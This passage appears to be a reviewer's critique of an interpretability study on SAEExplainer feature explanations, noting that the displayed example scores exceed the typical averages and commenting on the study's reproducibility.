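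**Displayed examples.** One table shows the explanations of two features at three stages of training. Both explanations' ten-sentence scores rise from 0 to a perfect 1.0, and the text gives no rule for choosing these features. SAEExplainer's average scores on the same two language models were between 46 and 58 per cent, so these examples are better than typical.

He and colleagues report all four seed scores, label the standard deviation, name GPT-5.4 mini as the evaluator and provide their code. They took the rival explanations from Neuronpedia, a live website, so the date of each download and a stored copy would make the comparison easier to repeat.
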